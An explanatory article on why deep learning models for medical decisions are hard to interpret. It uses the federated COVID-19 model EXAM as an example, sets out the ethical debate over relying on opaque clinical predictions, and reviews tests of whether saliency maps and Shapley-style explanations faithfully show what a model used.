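# Why deep learning models are hard to interpret for medical decisions, and whether federated training makes it worse

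## How a deep model makes a clinical prediction and how hospitals train one together

Deep learning builds prediction programs from examples. To build one that recognises pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers collect thousands of X-rays that doctors have already labelled and run a procedure that adjusts the program until its answers match the labels. They do not write the rules for recognising pneumonia themselves. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 1,000 medical devices that use artificial intelligence, over 800 of them in the previous five years (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025, *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI*).

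Many of these programs make predictions that even their builders cannot readily explain for a particular patient, a problem older clinical calculators did not have. A model is a *black box* when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even if they can see every number in it.

Training a good model also requires data from many and varied patients, more than most hospitals treat, but privacy rules and the commercial value of records discourage hospitals from sharing them. *Federated learning* lets hospitals train a shared model by exchanging updates to the model while each keeps its own patients' data. Ciupek, Malawski and Pieciak (2025), in *Federated Learning*, counted 279 papers on its use in medical imaging for the latest year of their search, which ended in November 2025, up from 21 for the earliest. Critics argue that the method adds a second kind of opacity to that of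 the model itself, because nobody can examine all of the training data. Hatherley and colleagues call this federation opacity.

### What a network computes

Suppose a patient arrives at an emergency department in 2020 with suspected COVID-19. Staff measure her oxygen saturation, blood pressure and breathing rate, run blood tests and take a chest X-ray. They want to know how much help with breathing she will need over the next few days. *Federated learning for predicting clinical outcomes in patients with COVID-19* (Dayan, Roth, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) describes EXAM, a model that twenty institutes on four continents trained to predict this. EXAM takes the X-ray and about 20 numbers from the patient's record (the article gives both 19 and 21) and returns two scores between 0 and 1, one for the next 24 hours and one for the next 72.

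A *neural network*, the kind of program that deep learning uses, consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total to the next layer. In most modern networks, it passes on zero if the total is negative, so a unit with inputs x₁, x₂ and so on computes max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b), where the w's are its weights and b is its constant. The last layer gives the prediction. The whole network is a function y = f(x, Θ), where x is the patient's data, y is the prediction and Θ is the full list of weights and constants.

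Training means finding a good set of weights, Θ. The developers start with arbitrary weights, run labelled cases through the network, and measure how far its outputs are from the labels, which is called the *loss*. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the loss. It moves each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process many thousands of times. For EXAM, the labels were based on patients' outcomes: 0 for breathing room air throughout the period, 0.25 for low-flow oxygen, 0.5 for high-flow oxygen or a mask ventilator, 0.75 for mechanical ventilation, and 1 for death.

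EXAM uses a 34-layer image network to reduce the X-ray to 512 numbers. A smaller network then combines these with the values from the record to produce the scores.

### Why the weights do not give a reason

EXAM's developers posted its weights online for anyone to download, but the weights are of little use to the patient's doctor. A much smaller network shows why. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced federated learning, used a network that reads a handwritten digit from an image of 784 pixels. It has two layers of 200 units and an output layer of ten. The first layer needs 784 × 200 weights and 200 constants, or 157,000 numbers. The second needs 40,200 and the last 2,010, which makes 199,210 for a toy problem. The paper's next larger model had 1,663,370, and clinical networks commonly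 have millions.

Size is only part of the trouble, since a long list of numbers could still be readable if each number stood for something. In the digit network, a single pixel affects a given output along 200 × 200 = 40,000 routes, some pushing the output up and others down. Which routes are open depends on the image, because units whose totals fall below zero pass nothing on. A weight that matters for one patient may therefore have no effect for the next. A weight's place in the list has no meaning either, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Nothing in the list corresponds to "low oxygen" or "shadow in the left lung". A doctor who had all of Θ could recompute the score, given enough time, but still couldn't give the patient a reason for it.

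There are two ways to get something closer to a reason, and much of the dispute over medical AI is about the difference between them. The first is to build an *interpretable model*, which is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. For example, a rule might give two points for oxygen saturation below 92%, one for age over 65 and one for a raised marker of inflammation, and advise admission at three points. A doctor can work out the score on paper and object to it, for instance because the sensor had slipped off the patient's finger and the two points for low saturation should not count.

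A *post-hoc explanation* uses a separate method to describe how a trained black-box model produced its output, without changing the model. For an X-ray, this is often a *saliency map*, a heatmap meant to show which parts of the image drove the output. For values from the record, it may be a list of *Shapley values*, which assign each input a share of the output. Because the explanation is computed separately from the prediction, it can misdescribe the model even when the prediction is correct. An explanation's *faithfulness* is the degree to which it reports what the model actually used. The points rule doesn't have this mismatch because its explanation is the calculation itself.

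### What EXAM achieved

Dayan and colleagues compared EXAM with models that each institute had trained only on its own patients. They measured accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the chance that a model gives a higher score to a patient who had the outcome than to one who did not; 0.5 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect. For oxygen needs at 24 hours, the single-institute models averaged 0.795 on their own institute's test patients, and EXAM averaged 0.920. Across all the institutes' test sets, the single-institute models' average fell to 0.667, while EXAM's stayed at 0.920. At 72 hours, EXAM scored 0.899, while the single-institute models scored 0.760 on their own institute's test patients and 0.669 elsewhere.

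The developers then tested the model, without further training, at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not helped train it. At the largest, with 840 patients, the average AUC for 24 hours was 0.944. EXAM identified 95% of the patients who needed a ventilator or died within a day, and correctly ruled out that outcome for 88% of the others. These are good results, but the 95% is based on only 22 patients. At the second hospital, the model identified every such patient, but there were only four. The three hospitals were also less separate from the training hospitals than the word "independent" suggests, because the ethics board of the Boston group Mass General Brigham covered all three of them and five of the training hospitals.

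*Pooled training*, the usual method, gathers all the data in one place. Dayan and colleagues had no pooled model to compare with EXAM because the records never left the institutes. Their results show that learning from 20 institutes beats learning from one, but not how much performance, if any, federated training lost compared with pooling the same 16,148 cases.

A hospital's gain from federated training also depends on its size and on the type of model. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) covers 17,022 patients in 21 Brazilian hospitals. Federated training raised the AUC of a small neural network by an average of 0.06 over local training. The average gain was 0.002 for logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the inputs. The substantial gains were mostly at hospitals with fewer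 than 500 patients.

EXAM's score was meant for triage. To illustrate how it could be used, Dayan and colleagues gave results from an earlier version of the model at the Boston hospitals. Of the patients below a low cut-off, 99.5% went home and did not return for treatment. Of those above a high cut-off, meant for intensive care, about half (50.3%) needed a ventilator or died. No regulator had approved EXAM when the article appeared, and its developers restricted it to research.

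### One round of federated training

McMahan and colleagues, who worked at Google, designed federated learning for mobile phones, with a great many devices that each hold a little data and drop in and out. Hospital networks are small and stable by comparison, and each *site* (a hospital or other institution that takes part) holds a large collection of records. The procedure is much the same:

1. A central server sends the current weights to the sites.
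2. Each site trains the model for a while on its own patients, starting from those weights.
3. Each site sends back its new weights, or the changes to them, with a count of the cases behind them. The records stay put.
4. The server averages what it has received, and the average becomes the starting point for the next round.

EXAM trained for 200 rounds, and in each round every participating site made one pass through its own cases. At the end, the developers kept the version with the best average score on patients the sites had set aside for checking.

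The standard rule for step 4 is *federated averaging*, or FedAvg, which weights each site by its number of patients:

w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k

Here w_k is the value that site k reached for some weight, n_k is its number of patients, and n is the total. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patients, and that after local training one weight is 0.5 in A, 0.2 in B and −0.4 in C. The shared weight is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.4) = 0.30 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.32. The server does the same for every other weight. Training on C's patients made this weight negative, but in the shared model it is well above zero. No one could recover the hospitals' values from 0.32 alone, since local values of 0.3, 0.6 and −0.4 would also have produced it.

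Federated training gives the same result as pooled training in one special case. If every site takes one plain training step using all its data, the average of the results equals one step on the pooled data, as McMahan and colleagues showed. But this requires an exchange with the server after every step. They therefore let sites take many steps between exchanges, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The result is then no longer guaranteed to match pooled training, because the longer the sites train alone, the further their models can drift apart before the server averages them.

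Averaging also works only if the sites begin each round from the same weights. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-reading networks on 600 images each. The average of the two was far worse than either network when they had started from different random weights, but better than both on the full set of images when they had started from the same ones. This fits the earlier point about the order of units. Two networks with similar solutions may use different units for the same function, so averaging them position by position can combine weights that do different jobs and damage both networks.

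Some layers of EXAM's image network rescale their inputs using statistics of the data passing through them, which works poorly when data differ between sites. The developers got the best results by freezing the image network, which they had already trained on a large collection of chest X-rays, so the 20 institutes jointly trained only the part that combines the image with the record.

### Differences between sites, and protection for patients

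*Heterogeneity*, called "non-IID data" in the technical literature, means that sites differ in their patients, equipment, labels or amount of data. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, describes several kinds, including differences in the proportion of each diagnosis and in the size of sites, and says real networks will probably mix them. The EXAM network did, since X-ray brightness varied with the make of scanner and one site had almost only mild cases. In *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients*, an early account of the project, Flores, Dayan and colleagues (2021) wrote that they had deliberately not harmonised the data, to keep conditions realistic. The damage may be modest until the differences are large. In *A Thorough Assessment of the Non-IID Data Impact in Federated Learning*, Jimenez, Hassanzadeh and colleagues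 (2025) split public datasets among 30 simulated sites and found that performance suffered mainly when the differences were extreme, though artificial splits are tidier than the differences between real hospitals.

Keeping records at each hospital does not fully protect them, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the updates. *Differential privacy* limits this by adding random noise during training, so that no single patient's record changes the model much. The usual method, from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), caps each example's influence on each training step before adding the noise, and tracks the total privacy loss. The noise tends to reduce accuracy. EXAM's developers tried a weaker protection, in which sites shared only the largest quarter of their weight changes, and performance held up. They described this as a differential privacy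 technique, but it adds no noise.

*Secure aggregation* hides the individual updates from the server, which sees only their total. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016), each pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. With the three hospitals above, whose contributions were 0.30, 0.06 and −0.04, let A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3. A then sends 7.30, B sends −1.94 and C sends −5.04. Each figure is meaningless alone, but together they sum to 0.32. (The real protocol draws these random numbers from a range wide enough to reveal nothing, and still works if participants drop out halfway.) Like the server, an auditor cannot tell which hospital sent a bad update.

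### Two questions

Suppose the emergency department sends the patient home because her EXAM score is low, and she asks why. Her doctor can tell her how often low scores have been right. One of the two questions at issue when hospitals use such models is whether that record can justify the decision to her, or whether she needs reasons that someone can check.

The other question is whether anyone can find a model's faults and trace them to their source. EXAM has at least two possible faults. Dayan and colleagues used the oxygen that patients received as a measure of the oxygen they needed, but early in the pandemic many hospitals gave high-flow oxygen as a precaution, so the scores may partly reflect local habit. And when a site had no values for a measurement, the developers filled the gap with the average from the Boston hospitals, even if the site was in another country. To learn how much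 either matters, someone would have to go through the cases that EXAM got wrong, and Dayan and colleagues had too little access to do so at most sites. They did examine failures at the largest outside hospital, where they described two missed patients. One had many values missing from the record, and the other had some missing and a blurred X-ray. This limitation comes with federated training. Rieke, Hancox and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *The future of digital health with federated learning* that developers who cannot see a site's data cannot examine individual failures to see what went wrong.

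## The arguments over relying on a model that cannot give its reasons

A man with heart failure is about to leave hospital. A deep learning model puts his risk of readmission within 30 days at 82% but gives no reasons. His doctor disagrees because his weight is steady, he understands his tablets, and his daughter has just moved in with him. The doctor would send him home today, but she could also keep him for two more days or give him one of the hospital's few places on a programme of home visits by nurses.

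She may be right, since his record probably doesn't mention the daughter. The model may be right, because of a pattern in his blood tests that she has missed. Or the number may come from a clerical error, such as another patient's admissions in his file. People who disagree about opaque models give different advice for this situation, and some think the hospital should never have put her in it.

### Four duties that seem to need reasons

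The case against opaque models has three premises:

1. A doctor who acts on a prediction must be able to justify the decision, notice when the prediction is wrong for this patient, share the decision with the patient, and answer for any harm.
2. Each of these duties calls for reasons that bear on this patient.
3. An opaque model supplies no such reasons.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues firmly that doctors should not let opaque models guide care. She wants designers to build interpretable models from the start, and she thinks that explaining black boxes afterwards is likely to prolong bad practice. If interpretable models can also match black boxes for accuracy, as she maintains, hospitals have little reason not to switch. The dispute is harder to settle when the opaque model predicts better.

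Hardly anyone disputes that opaque models give no reasons. The weak point is the claim that every one of the duties needs them.

In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch (2021) argue that a doctor cannot both follow a better-performing system that gives no reasons and practise patient-centred medicine, the ideal that doctor and patient decide together. They assume that AI systems will come to outperform doctors, who will then have an obligation to follow them, just as a general practitioner who is unsure of a scan should follow a specialist. But patient-centred medicine requires information that both doctor and patient can understand. In their example, a network that uses hundreds of variables puts a woman called Mary at 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer. She asks why her risk is so high, and her doctor can tell her only that the network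 is very reliable. In a second version, the network ranks surgery to remove both breasts far above the hormone treatment she would prefer, and the doctor cannot say why.

Patients can still learn much of what they need for a decision when the model gives no reasons. The man with heart failure can still hear what a relapse would involve, what the nurses would do and what two more days on the ward would mean for him. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue similarly that patients lose their autonomy when a system leaves them no choice, whether or not anyone can see how it works. On this view, doctors need to explain the options rather than the algorithm.

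Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that an opaque system can contain value judgements that nobody notices. If it recommends chemotherapy, neither doctor nor patient can tell how it balances pain against a longer life. This is a good objection to systems that recommend treatments, but a weaker one to systems that estimate a risk. It would apply to the readmission model if the software turned its 82% estimate into a recommendation to keep the patient in hospital, because someone would then have decided how many extra days in hospital are worth one avoided readmission.

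*A dialectical lens for AI and medical humanities*, a 2026 article, argues that consent becomes a formality when patients cannot follow the logic behind a treatment plan. By that standard, consent would also be a formality in much of ordinary medicine, since patients agree to drugs and operations whose workings they could not describe. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, argues instead that rigorous validation can supply much of the explainability that patients and doctors need to be autonomous.

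In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) distinguishes trust from reliance. A burglar relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine, but he does not trust her the way a man in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has looked after him for 15 years. On the philosophical accounts that Hatherley uses, we can trust only someone who can feel goodwill towards us or be blamed for letting us down, and neither is possible for a model. If doctors come to defer to models, reliance will replace patients' trust. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account does allow for trust in AI.

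Whoever is right about the word "trust", Hatherley's argument does not depend on a model being unable to give its reasons, because a points rule that a doctor can work out on paper has no goodwill either. The argument supports keeping the doctor in charge, and in the readmission case she still answers for the discharge. Durán and Jongsma add that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which few of them fully understand. However, *Application of Artificial Intelligence in Cancer*, a 2026 review, says it is not fully resolved who is responsible when AI-supported diagnoses harm patients.

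The lack of reasons matters most when the doctor has to notice an error. She knows about the man's daughter, but to combine that with the model's 82%, she needs to know whether the figure already reflects how he lives. If the model counted him as living alone, she should lower the figure a lot. If it had no information about his home, she should lower it a little, and if it took the daughter into account, she should leave it as it is. With a points rule she could find the entry for living alone and remove it, but with an opaque model she has to guess which case applies.

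Even so, people do not always use a model's workings when they can see them. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, an account of a 2020 talk by the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, describes an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious errors when they could see the model's formula than when they could not.

### Proven accuracy in place of reasons

In a 2019 essay that Bjerring and Busch quote and answer, the philosopher Alex John London denied that doctors need reasons of this kind. He noted that much of medicine works without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium for mood disorders without being sure how it works. Theories can also mislead doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible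 would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. Careful testing has often been a better guide than explanation. Using a less accurate model also leads to more missed diagnoses and needless tests. London concluded that a general preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for those harms.

He argues instead that developers should test a model for one specific task on several datasets, compare it with usual care in trials that measure patient outcomes, and keep auditing it in use. EXAM, the COVID-19 model, had test results from outside hospitals when it appeared, but no trial had compared care with and without it.

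If the readmission model has passed such tests, its record may be better than the doctor's own. London's argument also limits what she can conclude from the 82%. He cites a readmission model that linked a negative cocaine test to a higher risk, which gives a doctor nothing to act on. He also cites a neural network that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death than other patients. Hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. The network's predictions were accurate for patients who received the usual care, but using them to decide who needed less care would have been dangerous. Similarly, the 82% is the man's risk under the hospital's current practices, and it does not show whether two more days or a nurse's visits would reduce it.

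London cited the asthma case as a reason to test each use of a model separately. But someone had to notice the pattern before anyone could ask what it meant. Testing the model's accuracy on similar patients would not have revealed it, because those patients had received the same care.

Bjerring and Busch respond to the comparison with drugs by arguing that even when nobody knows a drug's mechanism, a doctor can usually tell the patient who took part in the trials, how researchers tested the drug and how large the effect was. A network, by contrast, might sort patients by a mixture of education, distance to work, coffee drinking, hair colour and holidays in Italy that makes sense to nobody. This argument is only half convincing, because a well-tested model comes with the same sort of record as a drug. But a doctor still can't tell a patient why the model placed them in the high-risk group.

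Another reply is that a model's accuracy can decline over time, while aspirin keeps working the same way. In an example from Véliz and colleagues, people in one postcode have more severe cancers because of a toxic factory, and a model rates doubtful scans from that postcode as serious. If the factory shuts five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may start to overdiagnose, and the unnecessary operations are hard to spot. Véliz and colleagues say that only randomised trials would reveal the problem, a position closer to London's than to Rudin's. But trials take time, and someone would have to keep repeating them. In an interpretable model the postcode would be visible, and anyone who knew about the factory could remove it.

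*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that preferring accurate black boxes to less accurate but more interpretable systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", London's phrase for the opposite preference. The benefit to patients depends heavily on what clinicians do with the output. If a doctor ignores every number she cannot reconcile with what she sees, the model's extra accuracy does not help her patients.

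### Trusting the process

London's argument does not explain why a good record should justify belief in one particular output. Durán and Jongsma explain this with *reliabilism*, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer cannot say how the process works. In their version, computational reliabilism, a doctor has good reason to believe a process's next result if the process gives trustworthy results most of the time. They argue that because people can establish that a medical algorithm is reliable without seeing inside it, doctors can have good reason to believe the output of a black box.

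Durán and Jongsma take four sources of evidence for reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers can check the program against known solutions and experimental data, test whether its results are an artefact of how they set it up, look at the history of successful and failed uses, and draw on expert judgement.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a justified belief settles what to do. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both would say they were putting safety first. In the same way, the doctor could accept the 82% and still send the man home because he would rather take the chance.

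But she does not accept it, and here reliabilism is less helpful, because reliability is an average over many patients and she needs to know about the patients on whom she and the model disagree. Suppose that in 100 cases both are right about 75, both are wrong about 10, the model alone is right about 10, and the doctor alone is right about 5. The model is right 85 times to her 80, and in the 15 disagreements it is right twice as often as she is. Always overruling it would therefore do harm on balance, but always deferring to it would lose the five cases she had right, and the overall figures do not show which five those are. Reasons might help her pick them out. So might a record of past disagreements and their outcomes, which a hospital could keep for any model, however opaque.

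Véliz and colleagues also point to an apparent inconsistency. Durán and Jongsma write that their account does not require transparency, but elsewhere in the article call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability. In their *Response to our reviewers* (2021), they describe trust as a matter of degree, which grows with the evidence and could draw on further sources, such as a measure of the model's uncertainty. They also expect doctors to understand the input data and to judge whether an output is reasonable. The first part of this advice is sound, because the doctor can check the man's file for another patient's admissions without understanding the network, but judging whether 82% is reasonable is what the doctor finds hard.

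### Explaining the black box afterwards

Another option is to keep the accurate black box and attach a post-hoc explanation. The doctor might see a list beside the 82%: three admissions in the past year, poor kidney function and eleven medicines. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) describes a near-consensus in favour of this approach among academics, governments and civil society groups.

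Durán and Jongsma object that this only moves the problem. If she trusts the network because of the list, she also needs a reason to trust the list, which comes from another algorithm that she cannot check. An interpretable model avoids this regress because it needs no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma discuss that option briefly, asking whether building interpretable algorithms would defeat the purpose of having AI.

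Babic and colleagues explain why a mismatch is to be expected. A typical explainer is a simple function that developers fit to the black box's outputs. If the fit were perfect, there would be no difference between the two, and the hospital could use the simple function instead. So the explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere, and the doctor cannot tell where. (The argument applies less directly to Shapley values. By definition, these add up to the difference between a patient's output and a reference output, although they do not show how the inputs combined.)

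Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box. Changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and users tend to fit explanations to what they already believe. The doctor may drop a sound objection because the list looks sensible, or dismiss a sound number because the list looks silly, and in both cases she still doesn't know whether the 82% is right.

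*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) similarly argues that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to build trust, provide transparency or reduce bias as people hope. In a talk, Ghassemi still recommended explanations for auditing models and finding their biases, but said that doctors at the bedside need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for instance because of the population it was trained on. How often explanations misdescribe models has to be measured, but the critics' argument requires only that it happens and that doctors cannot tell when.

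*Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) defends the tools, reporting that explainable AI has already improved clinicians' ability to diagnose disease. But its example is a stroke model as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score, and Babic and colleagues expressly leave such interpretable models out of their main criticism. A better defence is that a rough explanation can still expose a bad input. If the list shows three admissions and the man has had only one, the doctor has found the clerical error. However, a plain display of the inputs would also have shown her the error, without making any claim about how the model used them.

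Babic and colleagues want regulators to ask for clinical trials, at least of riskier devices, rather than explanations. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and watch the output. If the model has an entry for living arrangements, the doctor could switch it from "alone" to "with family" and see how much the 82% falls. This would test the network directly, so she would not have to rely on a second model that might misrepresent it. A lower number still would not prove that the daughter's presence protects him.

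They make an exception for rationing. If a model decides who gets a scarce dialysis machine, they would have hospitals use an interpretable model from the start, even if it is somewhat less accurate, because patients are owed a fair procedure that they can see in advance. The same reasoning would apply if the readmission score decided who got the nurses' visits.

*The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) compares post-hoc explanation, reliabilism and interpretable design, and finds interpretable design the most promising. Grote holds that opacity matters to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works outside the setting where it was developed, or for clinicians and models to make good decisions together. Simple models still need to be shown to meet these goals. The experiment in Ghassemi's talk suggests that a visible formula can make people less alert to mistakes, and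 London noted that even linear formulas and sets of rules become impossible to follow once they are complex enough.

### What a patient needs in order to object

The man himself might think the number is wrong, or he might agree with it and resent being sent home. *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* (Ploug and Holm, 2025) starts from the patient's questions and borrows the philosopher John Passmore's idea that an explanation works only if it removes the particular puzzlement behind the question. For example, telling an adult that all men are mortal does not explain why Jones died.

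A patient may be unsure how certain a diagnosis is, surprised by it, or suspicious of how the doctor reached it. A surprised patient needs a contrastive explanation, which covers why one thing happened rather than another. For example, a patient told to stay in hospital might ask why the patient in the next bed, with the same condition, went home. Explanation tools generally list what contributed to the output but not why the alternative was rejected. Ploug and Holm's point about contrast holds, but they go too far in saying that most of these tools explain a system only in general. Shapley values, for example, can be calculated for one patient at a time.

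Patients who distrust an outcome may need a way to contest it, which in some cases could include a right to a second opinion. Ploug and Holm argue that an explainer's output will rarely make much difference to them, because patients usually object when something seems wrong in their own case, and facts about the inside of the model seldom settle that. Patients may instead want to know who developed the model, whether anyone has tested it for bias, or why the doctor followed it.

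This underrates what a patient can do with the details. If he sees "three admissions" on a list, he can point out that he had only one, although a copy of the inputs would let him do the same. But he cannot argue about the weight an opaque model gives those admissions. If all three were real but two were for a broken wrist, under a points rule he could say that those two should not count, and the doctor could subtract their points and see the new score.

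### Who needs which explanation

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "explanation" as one thing that everybody needs. In the readmission case, four people have different questions.

| Who asks | The question | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Is the 82% wrong for this man, and does it already reflect what I know? | The inputs, a warning if he is unlike the patients in the training data, and the record of past disagreements |
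| Patient | Why should I stay, and how can I object? | The doctor's reasons, including why the alternatives are worse, and a way to correct the record or get a second opinion |
| Developer | Does the model use something it should not? | Patterns across many patients, especially the cases it got wrong |
| Regulator | Does using the model this way help patients, and does it still? | Trials, tests at several hospitals, continued monitoring, and a readable rule where the score rations care |

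Post-hoc explanations suit developers best, because a developer can treat a suspicious pattern as a hypothesis and test it. A misleading explanation then wastes some time, whereas at the bedside it could harm a patient. Regulators mostly need evidence that the model works, as London and Babic and colleagues argue, except where the score decides who gets scarce care. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) note in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* that the appropriate form of an explanation depends on the data and the setting, and might be highlighted text in one case and a table of measurements in another.

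Even without an account of the network's reasoning, the doctor can check the file for errors, ask whether anyone has tested the model on patients like hers, and find out whether it has any information about life at home. If the file is correct and the model has a good record, the daughter is her best reason to overrule it, because that information may not have been among the model's inputs. The man's steady weight is a weaker reason if the model already had his weight.

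## Tests of whether explanation tools show what a model used

Babic and colleagues argued that a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model must misdescribe the model in some cases. They left open how often and how badly this happens, which researchers have tried to measure, mostly on chest X-rays. Most explanation tools have failed at least one test, although some of the tests have proved unreliable.

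### How the main tools work

*Gradient saliency* uses the same calculus as training, but it holds the weights fixed and computes how the output score S changes with each pixel x, written ∂S/∂x. Pixels with large values appear bright. The map therefore shows which pixels would change the score if they were altered very slightly, which is not always what a doctor wants to know. For example, if the score rises as a shadow on the lung gets denser and then levels off, a very dense shadow has a gradient of zero, even though the diagnosis depends on it. *Integrated Gradients* avoids this problem by adding up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values as it passes gradients back through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

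*Grad-CAM* is for convolutional networks, whose layers slide small filters across the image. The last of these layers produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording how strongly one filter responded in each part of the image. Grad-CAM takes the average gradient of the score with respect to each grid, uses it as that grid's weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

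Here A₁ is the first grid and α₁ is its average gradient. For an X-ray 224 pixels wide, the grid is often 7 × 7, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. This is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

*Occlusion* covers one patch of the image, runs the model again and records the change in the score. If covering the lower left lung cuts a pneumonia score from 0.9 to 0.4, that patch gets a value of 0.5. The method needs no access to the weights. It can miss evidence that appears twice, because covering one of two shadows may not change the score if the other is enough. If the cover is a grey square, the score may also fall only because the training images contained no such squares.

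The other two tools work on records as well as images. Suppose a readmission model has only two inputs and gives these risks:

| | Lives with family | Lives alone |
|---|---|---|
| No admissions in the past year | 20% | 30% |
| Three admissions | 50% | 82% |

The patient has had three admissions and lives alone, so the model gives him an 82% risk. *LIME* (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes altered copies of him, runs each through the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to the copies that are more like him. If it gives no weight to the copy that differs from him in both inputs, a weighted sum can match the other three risks exactly, with 52 points for the admissions and 32 for living alone. That sum would give the remaining copy a risk of −2%, but LIME is only meant to be accurate near the patient it explains.

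*Shapley values* start from a reference patient, here someone with no admissions who lives with family, and change the inputs one at a time to match the real patient. Changing the admissions first raises the risk from 20% to 50%, and living alone then adds 32 points. Changing the living arrangements first adds 10 points, and the admissions then add 52. Averaging over the two orders gives the admissions (30 + 52) / 2 = 41 points and living alone (32 + 10) / 2 = 21. The two values add up to 62, the gap between 20% and 82%. For n inputs, the value of input i is

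φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest have the reference values. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With 20 inputs there are over a million sets, so software usually approximates the sum. The values depend on which reference patients are used.

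The same prediction now has two correctly calculated explanations. Changing one entry at a time gives 52 and 32 points, while the Shapley values are 41 and 21. The difference matters to a doctor who knows that the man's daughter has moved in. If the doctor corrects the entry to "with family", the model's risk estimate falls by 32 points to 50%. Subtracting the Shapley value for living alone, 21 points, would give 61% instead.

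### Scrambling the network

If a saliency map shows what a network has learned, the map should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how closely the maps still resembled the originals. Second, they shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

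Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's layers were randomised, as they should. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, showed no change however many layers were random. Both draw sharp outlines of whatever is in the picture, much like an edge detector, which uses no model or training data. Integrated Gradients fell in between. Its pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost as soon as the top layers were random, but the bird in the test photograph was still recognisable after several more. The method multiplies gradients by the image, so the shapes in the image show through. In the same way, a radiologist might see a neat outline of the heart in a map from a network with random layers.

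Later work has made the verdict on particular methods less certain. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2021 reply, found that the results depend on the task. When several objects appeared in the image and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. It also passed on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), which counted a method as sensitive to the weights if scrambling the network changed a map at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray. By that standard, five of eight methods failed on one dataset and two on the other. A hospital therefore can't rely on published results and needs the test run on its own kind of image and network.

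### Comparing maps with what radiologists see

Arun and colleagues had three other criteria. The first was whether the bright area matched the diseased area, which they scored from 0 to 1 with a measure that rewards covering the diseased area and little outside it. For pneumothorax (air around the lung), the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained specifically to outline pneumothorax scored 0.404. As a baseline, they used the average of all the outlines in the training and validation images, which was the same for every patient. It scored 0.142, and only one method, XRAI, did significantly better. For pneumonia, the average box scored 0.465, and again only XRAI beat it, with 0.519.

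For the remaining two criteria, which concerned stability, Arun and colleagues compared maps from two separately trained networks of the same design, then from networks of different designs. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the outlining network scored 0.976 for pneumothorax, the best saliency method 0.643 and the worst 0.176. This finding is weaker evidence than the first, because two equally accurate networks may use different features, and faithful maps of them would then differ.

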